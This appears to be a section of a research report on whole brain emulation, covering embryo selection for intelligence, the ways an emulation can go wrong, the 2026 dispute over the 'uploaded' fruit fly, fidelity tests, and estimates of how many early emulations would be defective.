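Testing existing adults is an easier way to find an intelligent person to emulate than genetic selection. In the earlier example, the top scorer among 1,000 people had an expected IQ of about 144. If 1,000 couples each used the 2026 score to choose the best of 10 embryos, and the operator tested all the children as adults, their average IQ would be about 107 and the top scorer's about 150.

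The extra six points would take 20 years and require 1,000 rounds of IVF. An operator could get the same result sooner by testing about 5,000 existing adults instead of 1,000. Once grown, a child might also refuse a scan that destroys the brain.

One round of embryo selection is therefore a poor way to find a better original, though it might be worthwhile for other reasons. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. An operator would be interested in genetic selection only if it could produce someone more capable than anyone now alive, and that would take many rounds.

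### Selecting over several generations

In 2009, Shulman described a way to fit many generations into a few years, usually called *iterated embryo selection*. He and Bostrom developed the method further in the 2014 paper. It would work as follows.

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, which Shulman and Bostrom allow up to six months for.
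3. Fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make another set of embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then place an embryo in a womb.

The embryos don't have to grow up between rounds of selection, so ten generations could take about five years. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of 10 embryos in each generation would add less than 65 IQ points after five generations and less than 130 after ten. They gave these as upper limits because each round uses up some of the useful variation. The five-generation limit is higher than the gain from choosing the best of 1,000 adults, and the ten-generation limit is higher than the roughly 97 points that separate the most able of ten billion people from the average.

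The limits assume perfect prediction. With the 2026 score, the first round would add about 7 points instead of 11.5, and later rounds would probably add less. Many of the variants in a score don't affect intelligence, but help predict it because people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. Each generation reshuffles the DNA and breaks some of these links, so the score gradually loses accuracy. Breeders handle this by measuring new animals and updating their predictions, but here nobody would have grown up to be measured.

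Shulman and Bostrom also warn that inbreeding could bring out harmful variants, as it did among the descendants of the Holstein bull Chief. They suggest starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove such variants. Either would cost money or reduce the gain in intelligence, and both would leave the child less closely related to any particular parents. This might put off a couple who want their own child, but an operator who only wants someone to scan would mind less. Such an operator would also need only one healthy adult to copy.

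The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. *Recent advancements to increase success in assisted reproductive technologies in cattle* describes the same scheme for livestock, and notes that in mice, scientists have turned stem cells into the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. Cattle breeders have a strong reason to pursue the scheme because pregnancy and the wait for sexual maturity still limit how fast they can improve a herd. If they succeed, their calves would provide early evidence about side effects.

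For humans, *Iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from such eggs or sperm will be born by 2033. Even if somebody began selecting over several generations that year, the first resulting children wouldn't be adults until the 2050s. Public opposition might delay them further. In three surveys, 13 to 28 percent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that IVF was similarly unpopular before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, but that approval rose sharply afterwards.

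### Effects on other traits

Selecting for one trait changes any others that depend on the same genes. American Holstein cows gave far more milk after 40 years of selection, but took longer to conceive. Gwern thinks intelligence is an unusually safe target, because the variants linked to it also tend to be linked to better health, and parents can score embryos for many traits at once and reject any with obvious drawbacks.

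The 2026 study supports this for small changes. Among American children, higher scores had mostly favourable links with 20 psychological traits, such as fewer symptoms of attention disorders and slightly better moods. The researchers had worried about autism in particular, but found no significant increase. Among British siblings, those with higher scores had more education and income and were a little less neurotic, but weren't measurably happier. The 20-trait comparison used unrelated children, so the researchers want larger studies of siblings to confirm it.

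None of this is good evidence about a child selected over ten generations. Healthy people have long carried these variants in ordinary mixtures, but nobody has ever carried nearly all of the favourable ones together. Their effects might no longer add together, or a drawback too small to notice within the normal range might become serious. The first such children would be an experiment whose result their parents would not know for years.

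Selection also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European people who supplied the data. In the American sample, the 2026 score's effect was 89 percent as large among Hispanic children as among those of European ancestry, 66 percent as large among African American children and 59 percent as large among East Asian children. The East Asian figure comes from only 136 children and is very uncertain. If the same drop applied between siblings, an African American couple choosing among 10 embryos could expect a gain of about 4.8 points instead of 7.3.

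### Growing a brain in software

If an operator could grow a brain in software, most of the laboratory work would disappear. Genomes would be files, and a program could produce a million virtual children of two real people in minutes by shuffling their DNA as reproduction does. The best of the million, chosen with the 2026 score, would be about 23 points above the couple's average. The program could then cross the best genomes with each other and run many generations in an afternoon.

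Turning a genome file into a mind is the hard part. A biological route would be to synthesize the DNA and put it into an embryo. Gwern estimated that synthesizing a whole human genome would cost about $1 billion, and expected the cost to fall to $10–30 million by around 2035. The child would still need 20 years to grow up. To avoid that wait, the operator would need a working model of how a brain develops and a simulated childhood for it to develop in, neither of which exists.

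A model that grows a brain from a genome would have to start with a single cell and predict which genes become active in each of its descendants, when those cells divide, where the young neurons move, and how their fibres connect to the right cells. It would also have to predict which synapses survive, since a growing brain makes far more than it keeps. A genome can be as small as 750 megabytes because the chemistry of cells carries out most of these steps, and the model would have to include that chemistry. Biologists have traced every cell division that turns a roundworm's egg into an adult, but no program can start with the worm's genome and produce its working nervous system. An emulation of an adult doesn't have to simulate development, because the adult's brain has already finished growing.

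Childhood would be difficult in a different way. A simulated infant would need a body to move and people to talk to, or it would probably grow up severely impaired, as neglected children do. If it ran at a hundred times human speed, an hour's conversation with a biological parent would last more than four days for the child. Its carers would have to be emulations running at the same speed, or the child would have to run at human speed and the operator would again have to wait 20 years.

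An operator could test the model only by raising children with it, which would again produce the defective minds that selecting genes was supposed to avoid, possibly in large numbers. Because IQ varies so much between people, detecting an average loss of 5 points with reasonable confidence takes about 36 children. If the developers went through 50 versions of the model, a number chosen only for illustration, they would raise up to 1,800 children. They could stop the worst versions early, but a fault that affected only reasoning or mood might not appear until adolescence.

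### Lower risk, smaller effect

When someone suggested selecting embryos, the person who proposed direct selection replied that this would typically carry much lower risks but have smaller effects. This is right for one round of embryo selection, which would add a few IQ points and create no more defective minds than ordinary reproduction does. It is less clearly right for ten generations, which could produce a large gain, perhaps larger than anything direct selection could achieve, but at greater risk, because the children would be much less like anyone who has lived. Growing the brains in software would keep the possible gain but lose most of the safety. The proposer also noted that the more intelligent people produced by embryo selection would be useful even if nobody ever managed to emulate a human brain.

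## How would early emulations go wrong, and would anyone notice?

Whichever mind an operator chose, someone would have to preserve the brain, scan it and turn the scan into a running model, and each step could introduce faults. The best guide to the symptoms is what doctors see when living brains fail in similar ways, but it is a rough one, because software can also fail in ways that no living brain can.

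### From the brain to the virtual body

The first damage could happen before the scan begins. Neurons start to deteriorate within minutes of losing their blood supply, so preservation chemicals have to reach the whole brain quickly. Regions they reach late may look blurred or torn in the images. Technicians then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, and losing several slices in a row severs every fibre that crosses the gap. The effect depends on where the damage is. Damage to the part of the brain stem that keeps people awake might leave the emulation permanently unconscious. The same amount of damage in the cortex might only stop it from recognising faces, as a small stroke can.

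The tracing software that mapped the male fly missed about a fifth of the receiving sites, and similar software could also join two separate neurons or cut one in half. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that synapses probably store memories, so missed synapses could appear as retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the scan. Such an emulation might speak and reason normally but not know its own children. Some patients with brain damage fill gaps in their memory with invented events that they sincerely believe. An emulation might do the same, which would make the fault harder to notice.

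Even a perfect wiring diagram leaves out most of the chemistry, so modellers would have to infer how strongly each synapse acts. Large mistakes across the whole brain could leave the emulation unresponsive or in a seizure. Smaller ones could change a person's abilities or mood. Linssen and Koene give the example of the COMT gene, which makes an enzyme that breaks down the signalling chemical dopamine at the front of the brain. People with one common version of the gene tend to do better on tests of working memory. A modeller who gave every emulation an average amount of dopamine would therefore make some think slightly worse than their originals, and others slightly better.

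The equations for the neurons can also be wrong, or the computer can solve them too crudely. A detailed model divides each neuron into thousands of compartments, which engineers merge to save computing power. The error grows gradually as they merge more, and they have no rule for when to stop. The simulation also advances in small time steps. If the steps are too long, signals that should arrive at slightly different moments arrive together, and neurons begin to fire in sync when they shouldn't. Halving the step usually doubles the computing needed, so an operator short of money would be tempted to accept some false synchrony, which at its worst could resemble a seizure.

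Other models leave out learning. An emulation with fixed synapses would have all its old memories but could not form lasting new ones. Henry Molaison, who lost this ability after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation afterwards and scored above average on an intelligence test. Other models leave out hormones and other slow chemical signals, which control sleep, hunger, alertness and mood. An emulation without them might be stuck in one state, perhaps always anxious or never interested in anything. Linssen and Koene think that simplified emulations might even suffer from mental disorders that don't occur in nature.

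A good brain model could still suffer in a bad virtual body. People who have lost a limb often feel pain where it used to be, and some people begin to hallucinate after a long time in darkness and silence. An emulation that received no signals from a heart, lungs or skin might have similar experiences. This is the easiest kind of fault to repair, because the operator can improve the virtual body without another scan. But an operator who saw only that the emulation was distressed might not know whether the fault was in the body or the brain model.

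### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

In March 2026, two people in an online discussion of a simulated fly disagreed about how much inaccuracy an emulation could tolerate. One was optimistic because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete some of their connections, round off their weights or add random noise, and argued that brains should cope at least as well because they evolved in noisy conditions. The other replied that these changes mostly introduce independent errors, whereas a single wrong assumption applied to the whole model is a systematic error that could push it into a completely different state.

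The second commenter's example was LSD. Perhaps one microgram of a 100-microgram dose reaches the brain, yet it transforms a person's experience for hours. One microgram is about 1.9 million billion molecules, or 2 to 20 per synapse, depending on the estimate of the number of synapses.

For example, suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs, and modellers misjudge the strength of each by about 20 percent, at random. The overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel, so the neuron's total input is wrong by only about 0.2 percent. If the modellers instead overestimate every input by 20 percent because they are wrong about one receptor, the total is 20 percent too high, however many inputs the neuron has.

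Missed synapses can cause both kinds of error. If the software misses a fifth of all synapses at random, every neuron receives about a fifth less input, and modellers can mostly correct this by strengthening the remaining synapses. The correction fails if the software misses some kinds of synapse more often than others. For example, if a neuron received 10,000 units of excitation and 9,000 of inhibition, its net input would be 1,000. If the software missed 20 percent of the excitation and 30 percent of the inhibition, the net input would rise to 1,700 (8,000 minus 6,300). Strengthening every remaining synapse by a quarter to restore the missing excitation would raise it further, to 2,125.

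Independent errors don't always cancel out. They do little harm where thousands of synapses do the same job, but a memory may depend on a particular set of synapses. Some systems also rely on very few neurons. A cluster of a few tens of thousands of cells in the brain stem supplies most of the brain with noradrenaline, a chemical that helps control alertness, and serious errors in tracing that cluster could affect the whole mind.

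LSD has large effects even on small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers who compared their model with such a dish would quickly notice if every simulated neuron behaved as though it were drugged. They could catch many other large faults just as easily, and the brain might tolerate the rest. This test works for any mechanism that is active in the dish, but it would not expose a missing mechanism that the brain uses only occasionally, such as during a fright, an infection or deep sleep. The emulation could work well for weeks and then fail the first time it needed that mechanism.

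### What the wiring leaves open

A wiring diagram narrows down how a brain might behave, but brains with the same diagram can behave very differently. For example, suppose two neurons excite each other through ten synapses in each direction. If each synapse passes on 9 percent of the activity it receives, a signal keeps 81 percent of its strength on each round trip and soon dies out. If each synapse in the same circuit passes on 11 percent, the signal grows by 21 percent on each trip until something else stops it.

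One way to choose between the possibilities is to use knowledge of what the circuit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network of 64 types of neuron from the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training the network to detect motion in moving images. The model's activity then matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments, though the team had not trained it on those recordings.

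This is the best evidence so far that wiring can reveal how a circuit works, but the circuit was unusually suitable. It repeats the same pattern of connections across the whole eye, so a small set of adjustable numbers can describe tens of thousands of neurons. Researchers also knew what the circuit was for, which nobody could specify for most circuits in a human cortex. The model represents a typical fly, not a particular one. According to Machine Learning for Science (2024), the blog of a research group that worked on the model, it also leaves out electrical synapses, glia (support cells), and neuromodulation, the slow chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond.

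Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have studied the general problem mathematically. As *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises their theory, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many different patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of the neurons can show which pattern is right. This is encouraging because nobody expects to record a whole human brain, but a small subset of its 86 billion neurons could still be very large. If researchers needed one neuron in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have to record 86 million, while the largest recordings in mice cover about one million. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that watching neurons is often not enough to determine a model's settings, so researchers may have to stimulate some neurons and see how the others react.

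Even with a finished map, experts can disagree about something as basic as how far a signal travels. Several analyses of the fly's wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, which suggests that signals could spread through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled activity along those paths and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, small groups of neurons work almost independently, and stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. Only experiments on living flies can show which is right.

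Human brains would probably be harder to interpret than fly brains. Mineault notes that flies' brains are wired similarly and that the wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the cortex of mammals. Settings that worked for modelling a fly might therefore not work for a person.

### Filling the gaps by training

Developers would be tempted to fill the remaining gaps with machine learning. They could leave every unknown number adjustable and train the emulation until it behaved like the original person. A critic of emulation research has warned that the result might match the person for half a minute and then slowly drift away, because it would learn from its experiences by rules that no human brain uses. Training tends to find rules that work, and most of those would not match a particular person's brain.

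Suppose that training left an emulation with memories that faded 1 percent a day faster than those of the person it was copied from. After a week, it would have lost about 7 percent of what it should have kept, which an ordinary memory test would probably miss. After a year, it would have lost about 97 percent. A developer who trained and tested the emulation on hour-long conversations would have seen no sign of this.

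Training could hide other faults. If the tracing software had missed a fifth of the synapses, training might strengthen the rest until the emulation spoke and reasoned normally, but it couldn't restore memories that the missing synapses had held. The operator would then see no outward sign that those memories were gone.

Lappalainen and colleagues avoided these problems by using measured wiring to determine most of their model and checking it against recordings not used in training. A human emulation would need the same kind of independent check. The more its developers relied on training, the more data they would have to hold back for testing, but they would be training it because data were scarce.

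### The "uploaded" fly

A claim in March 2026 to have uploaded a fly showed how hard it is to judge an emulation by watching it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, published on 8 March, Michael Andregg (2026), the chief executive of Eon Systems, described the company's simulated insect as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". In the company's video, a fly walked around a virtual sandpit, stopped to clean itself, and ate a piece of banana while dots representing its neurons flickered beside it.

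Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained the method. The team had connected Shiu's model of the fly's brain to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a real fly. When the virtual fly touched sugar, the program switched on the brain model's taste neurons. The brain model then ran for 15 milliseconds, and the program read the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. The body moved for 15 milliseconds in response, and the cycle repeated.

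The brain model did much less than the video implied. One type of descending neuron set the fly's forward speed and two others steered it, but controllers inside the body model moved the legs. The controllers' developers had already trained them to imitate the steps of real flies. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. The team also chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. Activity in the visual system filled much of the screen, but Eon described it as "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on what the fly did.

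*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), from the Carboncopies Foundation, the non-profit where Linssen and Koene work, objected that a body with built-in walking skills can hide a brain model's failures. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the body's controllers still turn it into a tidy step. The virtual world was also so simple that there may have been only one sensible thing for the fly to do at any moment. A short script that told the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward might have produced nearly the same video.

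Other scientists criticised the evidence. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said that Eon had still not explained the 91 percent figure and added, "Also, the fly does not fly." According to the article, the simulation also combined data from several animals, so it is unclear which fly Eon could have uploaded. Srinivas Turaga, who helped develop the visual model that Eon used, told The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the same body might produce a walking fly.

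Andregg stood by the claim but told The Verge that uploading was not "a binary concept" and had different levels. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, conceded more to the critics, telling The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name. Eon was much more careful in its technical account than in the announcement. It listed learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger among the things largely missing, and warned against treating the fly as proof that wiring alone is enough.

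Andregg is right that fidelity comes in degrees. But if using measured wiring is enough to make a model a partial upload, Shiu's brain model was one before Eon gave it a body, and so were many others. The word "upload" would then no longer indicate whether a particular animal's mind was running. Viewers couldn't find this out from the video either. Scientists were suspicious from the start, but they needed the written explanation to see how much the body was doing by itself.

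The same problem came up in September 2026, when the release of the male fly's wiring diagram set off a wave of home-made demonstrations. Mineault looked into one in which a fly appears to play the video game Beat Saber, and found that its creator had trained the system on a single song. The system failed on other songs and made little use of what the fly could see.

### A worm that walks like a fly

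The "digital sphinx", the worm's nervous system that made a fly's body walk, was partly a reply to Eon. Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington had started the project with Tuthill a few months before Eon's video came out, and rushed to finish a paper once it did.

The team connected 148 sensors in the fly's legs and body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They left the worm's wiring unchanged and used recordings of walking flies to train only the artificial network that drove the 42 virtual motors in the fly's legs. The walk was lifelike even though a fly uses more neurons to drive its leg muscles than a worm has in its whole body.

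The artificial network did all the learning, so the worm's neurons only had to supply varied activity in time with the fly's steps. Tuthill's team argued that a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

The journal eLife published the paper with comments from three reviewers, who supported the warning but found weaknesses in the experiment. One noted that the team had not tried the random network or a shuffled version of the worm's wiring, so the explanation was still a guess. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, by wriggling, so the artificial network might have been using a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The third doubted that the model was meaningless, since flies also generate the basic rhythm of walking in simple circuits, and suspected that the same result would be harder to get with a task such as navigating by sight.

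Even if the worm's rhythms helped, the sphinx shows that a realistic walk is poor evidence that the right brain is producing it. Because of these objections, though, we can't conclude that any nervous system could produce any behaviour.

The third reviewer also asked whether the team could have discovered the model's error from the results alone if they hadn't built it in. This matters for human emulation because operators wouldn't know about a fault in advance. The human equivalent of Eon's walking controllers might be a language model placed between an emulation's speech areas and its listeners. It could turn garbled brain activity into fluent, friendly sentences, and the emulation's family might enjoy the conversation without noticing the fault.

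### Checks that could help

Carboncopies argues that developers should judge an emulation by how closely it matches the original, not by how well it performs. For example, an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. Behaviour is part of this comparison, but the sphinx shows why behaviour alone isn't enough.

The simplest addition is to damage the emulation on purpose. If the sphinx's fly body had still walked after the worm's wiring was shuffled, that would have shown that the wiring didn't matter, even to someone who didn't know it came from a worm. An operator could do the same with an emulation's trained parts and measured parts. If scrambling the measured wiring made little difference to a conversation, something else would be producing it. On a human emulation, however, this test could mean running a badly damaged mind.

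Researchers can also compare an emulation's internal activity with that of the original brain. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing how often and how regularly neurons fire, how closely groups of neurons keep in step, and how the network reacts to a stimulus. The emulation can't be expected to match the original signal for signal, because a living brain doesn't respond in exactly the same way twice. Its activity should differ from the original's by no more than the original's varied from one occasion to another.

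*Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* gives an example of this kind of check in flies. The researchers silenced different types of visual neuron in male flies and recorded how their courtship changed. They then trained a network to reproduce those changes when the matching part of the network was switched off. When they recorded five of the neuron types in living flies, they found that the network had largely predicted their responses, despite being trained only on behaviour. This is encouraging for training on behaviour, provided that the training includes the effects of interventions and that someone checks the network's internal activity afterwards.

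Interventions are also useful tests, because a model that has only learned to copy ordinary behaviour will often respond wrongly to an unusual disturbance. One team simulated 4,604 neurons involved in controlling a fly's front legs and used the model to find which signals from the brain should trigger rhythmic stepping. They then used light to activate neurons that carry such signals in living flies and found supporting evidence. For a human emulation, doctors might record how a volunteer's brain responds to a magnetic pulse, a sedative or a strong coffee, and later give the emulation a simulated equivalent. Drug tests would be especially good at exposing systematic errors in the simulated receptors.

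If the scan destroys the brain, the original person has to be tested beforehand for any later comparison with the emulation. Suppose a test score is typically off by 5 points. If the original and the emulation each took the test once, the difference between their scores would typically be off by about 7 points, so a real loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. The operator could restore the emulation and test it 25 times, which would cut the error in its average score to 1 point. But the original could not be tested again, so the difference would still be off by about 5 points. If the original had also taken 25 versions of the test before the scan, the error in the difference would fall to about 1.4 points.

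Linssen and Koene list many tests that could go into such a profile, including planning puzzles, tests of how many items a person can keep in mind, and questions about private memories. The memory questions would be most useful if their answers appeared nowhere in the training data. They suggest running the tests as soon as the emulation starts, since waking up as software would soon change anyone's goals and outlook. Early testing separates copying errors from the effects of a strange new life, but it would miss slow divergence. To find that, the operator would have to run the emulation for a long time, and there would be no original to compare it with.

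An emulation could report that something was wrong, and its own account might be the best evidence of pain or fear. That account would be less reliable about faults that affect judgement. Some stroke patients insist that a paralysed arm works normally, and an emulation could just as sincerely deny that it had lost a memory or that its personality had changed. Friends might notice changes that the emulation couldn't, but they would have to decide whether a fault or the experience of being uploaded had caused them.

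Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies, where researchers can record much of the brain's activity, map the wiring of the same individual, and check the model against that animal. This could show which biological details a faithful emulation needs before anybody tries to emulate a person, although a fly cannot report feeling unwell.

Linssen and Koene write that there is no accepted set of tests for checking an emulation's brain activity or behaviour, and that nobody knows what scores would be good enough. They regard even a comprehensive set as necessary but not sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the first shared benchmarks measure how well a model predicts neural activity from earlier recordings and wiring, but they also want tests of behaviour and of responses to interventions. Carboncopies is developing a Brain Emulation Challenge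 to work on the problem, and Eon has promised to publish its own framework for describing how faithful an upload is.

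## What share of early emulations should we expect to be defective?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate, so anyone who wants one has to build it from parts. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that "early brain scans might be flawed, leading to brain-damaged emulations", but gives no rate. Zanichelli and colleagues do not address whether an emulation would keep its original's personality, though a changed personality is one of the likelier defects.

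### Three separate rates

An emulation could turn out defective for three kinds of reason, and each has its own probability.

- The **method fault rate** is the chance that a way of preserving, scanning and modelling brains contains a serious systematic error, which would harm nearly every emulation made that way.
- The **scan failure rate** is the share of emulations that go wrong even though the method is sound, perhaps because the preservation chemicals reached one person's brain too slowly.
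- The **alteration failure rate** is the share of deliberate changes that leave a variant impaired. It matters only to operators who alter copies.

A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, argues that people differ mostly in their wiring and much less in the rules by which their neurons learn, so researchers might have to work out those rules only once. That would save a great deal of money, but every emulation would then share any error in the rules. According to the memo, slightly wrong rules would probably produce a recognisable person whose learning, emotions and personality had shifted, much as they can after years on a drug. Such an emulation would be defective even if it could do a job.

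### Why an average misleads

Suppose a method has an even chance of being faulty, and that a faulty method spoils 95 percent of emulations while a sound one spoils 5 percent. Both percentages are invented for illustration. The expected share of defective emulations is then 50 percent, but an operator who made 20 emulations would almost certainly get either about 19 defective ones or about one. The chance of getting between 8 and 12 is roughly three in a million.

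If the first emulation is healthy, the method is probably sound, and the chance that the next one will be defective drops from 50 percent to 9.5 percent. If the first is defective, that chance rises to 90.5 percent. This is a strong reason to make one emulation and study it before making any more.

But the operator has to be able to recognise a defective emulation. If the tests caught only half of the defective ones, the next emulation would still have a more than one in three chance of being defective, even if the first seemed healthy.

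Copying widens the range of possible outcomes further, because every copy of a bad scan is defective. Suppose an operator scans ten people and doesn't notice that one scan has gone wrong. With 100 copies of each person, 10 percent of the running minds are defective. If customers order 1,000 copies of the faulty one and only ten of each of the others, the share is 92 percent. Operators would usually prefer to copy healthy minds, which would lower the share, but an employer might be willing to use copies of a good accountant who had lost all memory of childhood.

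Cost would probably limit copying at first. The memo estimates that each human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Even at about five times human speed, the memo's maximum, one subjective year would cost roughly $35 million to $140 million. Nobody would make a thousand copies at that price, but developers would also be tempted to end their tests early.

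### Trials in stages

A careful developer would run a few emulations, look for faults, revise the method and try again. Suppose that each revision works with probability p, and let E be the expected number of failed revisions before the first success. With probability p there are no failures. Otherwise there is one failure, and the developer is back at the start. So

E = (1 − p) × (1 + E), which gives E = (1 − p) / p

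The expected number of minds run on failed revisions is the expected number of failed revisions times the number of minds run on each. If p, the chance that a revision works, is 0.1, the developer should expect nine failed revisions, and running five minds on each would put 45 minds through a faulty method. The expected number of failed revisions is one if p is 0.5 and 49 if p is 0.02.

Luck could change these numbers a lot. If p is 0.1, the developer has about an even chance of succeeding after six or fewer failures, but a 12 percent chance of failing at least 20 times first. Uncertainty about p also raises the expected number of failures. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.01, the expected number is 54, the average of 9 and 99. Using the average p of 0.055 would give only about 17.

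The formula assumes developers learn nothing from failures. If p started at 0.1 and rose by 0.1 after each failed revision, the expected number of failures would fall from nine to fewer than three. Working out why an emulation failed could therefore spare more minds than any other precaution.

The number of minds run on each revision depends mainly on how quickly faults become apparent. If symptoms appeared at once, a developer who ran one emulation at a time and stopped at the first defective one would create one defective mind for each faulty revision. If symptoms took a year to appear and the developer started a new emulation every month, there would be about a dozen by then. Rarer faults also take more emulations to detect. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects one emulation in five, the developer would need to run 14.

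The memo predicts at least one or two rounds of tests on mice, and possibly many more, before anyone scans a person. Success in mice would raise p for the first human attempt, but nobody knows by how much.

### What neuroscientists expect

The closest thing to expert opinion on the method fault rate is a survey of 312 neuroscientists, *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025). Participants estimated the probability that an animal's brain, successfully preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling, could in theory be used to build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median estimate was 40 percent if researchers had recorded brain activity only from other animals of the species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded from that animal's own brain.

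These answers don't imply that 60 percent of emulations would be defective. The researchers asked whether a faithful emulation is possible at all, given ideal preservation and future technology, so early attempts should do worse than the answers suggest. On the other hand, the researchers counted a copy as an emulation only if nobody could tell its behaviour apart from the original's. A copy with a slightly worse memory would fail that standard but might still live well.

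Participants also estimated the chance that a preserved brain would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. Many of the doubters seem to think that a brain's structure is not enough without recordings of its activity. If they are right, every emulation built from structure alone would lack something important, however carefully the technicians worked, and if they are wrong, none would have that particular fault. The median is therefore less useful than the pattern of answers, because it again averages two very different possibilities.

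The survey is weak evidence even on this point. Only about 12 percent of the memory specialists it reached replied, along with 7 percent of the other neuroscientists. Respondents who knew more about memory, preservation or neural modelling did not give clearly different estimates. Some respondents called their answers guesswork.

McKenzie, who co-authored the survey and works for a non-profit that preserves brains, thinks the median is too low. McKenzie's main argument in *How likely is brain preservation to work* is that long-term memories survive cardiac arrest, when brain activity stops, so they must be stored in stable physical structures. This is a good reason to think the information is there, but a weaker reason to expect an early emulation to work, because developers would also have to know how to read it.

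McKenzie also divides the chance of reviving a preserved person into six steps and warns against multiplying their probabilities, since most of the steps depend on whether preservation keeps the essential information. The same warning applies to emulation. Suppose that preservation, scanning, tracing, estimating the cells' properties and modelling the neurons each have a 90 percent chance of being good enough. If the steps are independent, all five succeed 59 percent of the time. If they succeed or fail together, for example because one good set of tests would catch mistakes in all of them, all five succeed 90 percent of the time. People who argue that emulation must fail because it has so many steps usually assume the steps are independent.

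### Cloned mammals

Cloning is one possible comparison because it also makes a new individual from an existing one. Biologists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus they have removed, then place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only live birth from 277 attempts.

That is a failure rate of more than 99 percent, but most of the failures were embryos that stopped developing long before they had a working brain. The equivalent for emulation is a program that never produces any organised activity. Such a failure would harm no new mind, although a destructive scan would still have killed the original person. The outcomes for clones that are born are a better guide to the share of defective minds.

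*Factors influencing the efficiency of generating genetically engineered pigs by nuclear transfer* (Kurome, Geistlinger and colleagues, 2013) gives unusually complete figures for pig cloning. Over three years, the researchers transferred 18,649 cloned embryos into 193 sows, which gave birth to 318 piglets. Of these, 75 were stillborn, 100 died soon after birth, and 97 were healthy. The other 46 died of infection, were killed by their mothers or were used immediately in experiments.

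Only about one cloned embryo in 190 became a healthy pig. Of the 272 piglets that were healthy, stillborn or died soon after birth, 64 percent were stillborn or died. Some piglets in ordinary litters die too, so cloning didn't cause every death, but the rate is very high for a technique that had been in use for more than a decade. The number of healthy piglets per litter also varied by season, from 0.8 for embryos transferred in summer to 2.2 for those transferred in winter. The scan failure rate for emulations might likewise depend on conditions that nobody had thought of as part of the method.

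Researchers who cloned rhesus monkeys found a fault that many of the clones shared. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the transfer of 484 cloned embryos into 96 surrogates. Only 35 implanted, most of the pregnancies failed at around 40 days, and the single monkey born alive died within a day. Compared with embryos made by ordinary fertilisation, the clones had lost chemical marks that control certain genes. Their placentas were also overgrown and contained calcium deposits.

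The team then moved the inner cells of each cloned embryo, which become the body, into the outer shell of a normally fertilised embryo, which becomes most of the placenta. This time 113 cloned embryos produced one healthy male, who was still alive more than two years later. One success is too few to tell how much the rate had improved, but it does show that researchers can sometimes work around a shared fault without fully correcting it, provided they have healthy individuals to compare with the defective ones.

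Emulation is probably easier than cloning in one way. Clones fail largely because a body cell's nucleus has to be reset to an embryonic state, and emulating an adult involves no such step. But emulation is probably harder in another way, because developers would have to get every part of the brain right themselves, whereas a surviving clone's brain grows in the ordinary way. Cloning also gives little reason to expect rapid improvement, since conventional methods still produce live births from only 1 to 3 percent of attempts in most mammals.

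### First trials in people

Drug trials in healthy volunteers look far more reassuring. Penn Today's *Serious adverse events rare* describes an analysis, led by University of Pennsylvania researchers, of early trials of non-cancer drugs. Of 11,028 volunteers who received a drug, 34 (about 0.3 percent) had a serious adverse event, and none died. About half of those events were unrelated to the drug or the trial procedures.

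An operator shouldn't expect early emulations to do this well. Drug developers usually begin with a dose far below the one they expect to have an effect, and raise it gradually. The closest an operator could come to this is to run an emulation for a few seconds, then stop it and examine the recording, which could reveal a seizure but not a failing memory. Drug-trial volunteers also keep their own healthy brains, and most drugs leave the body within days.

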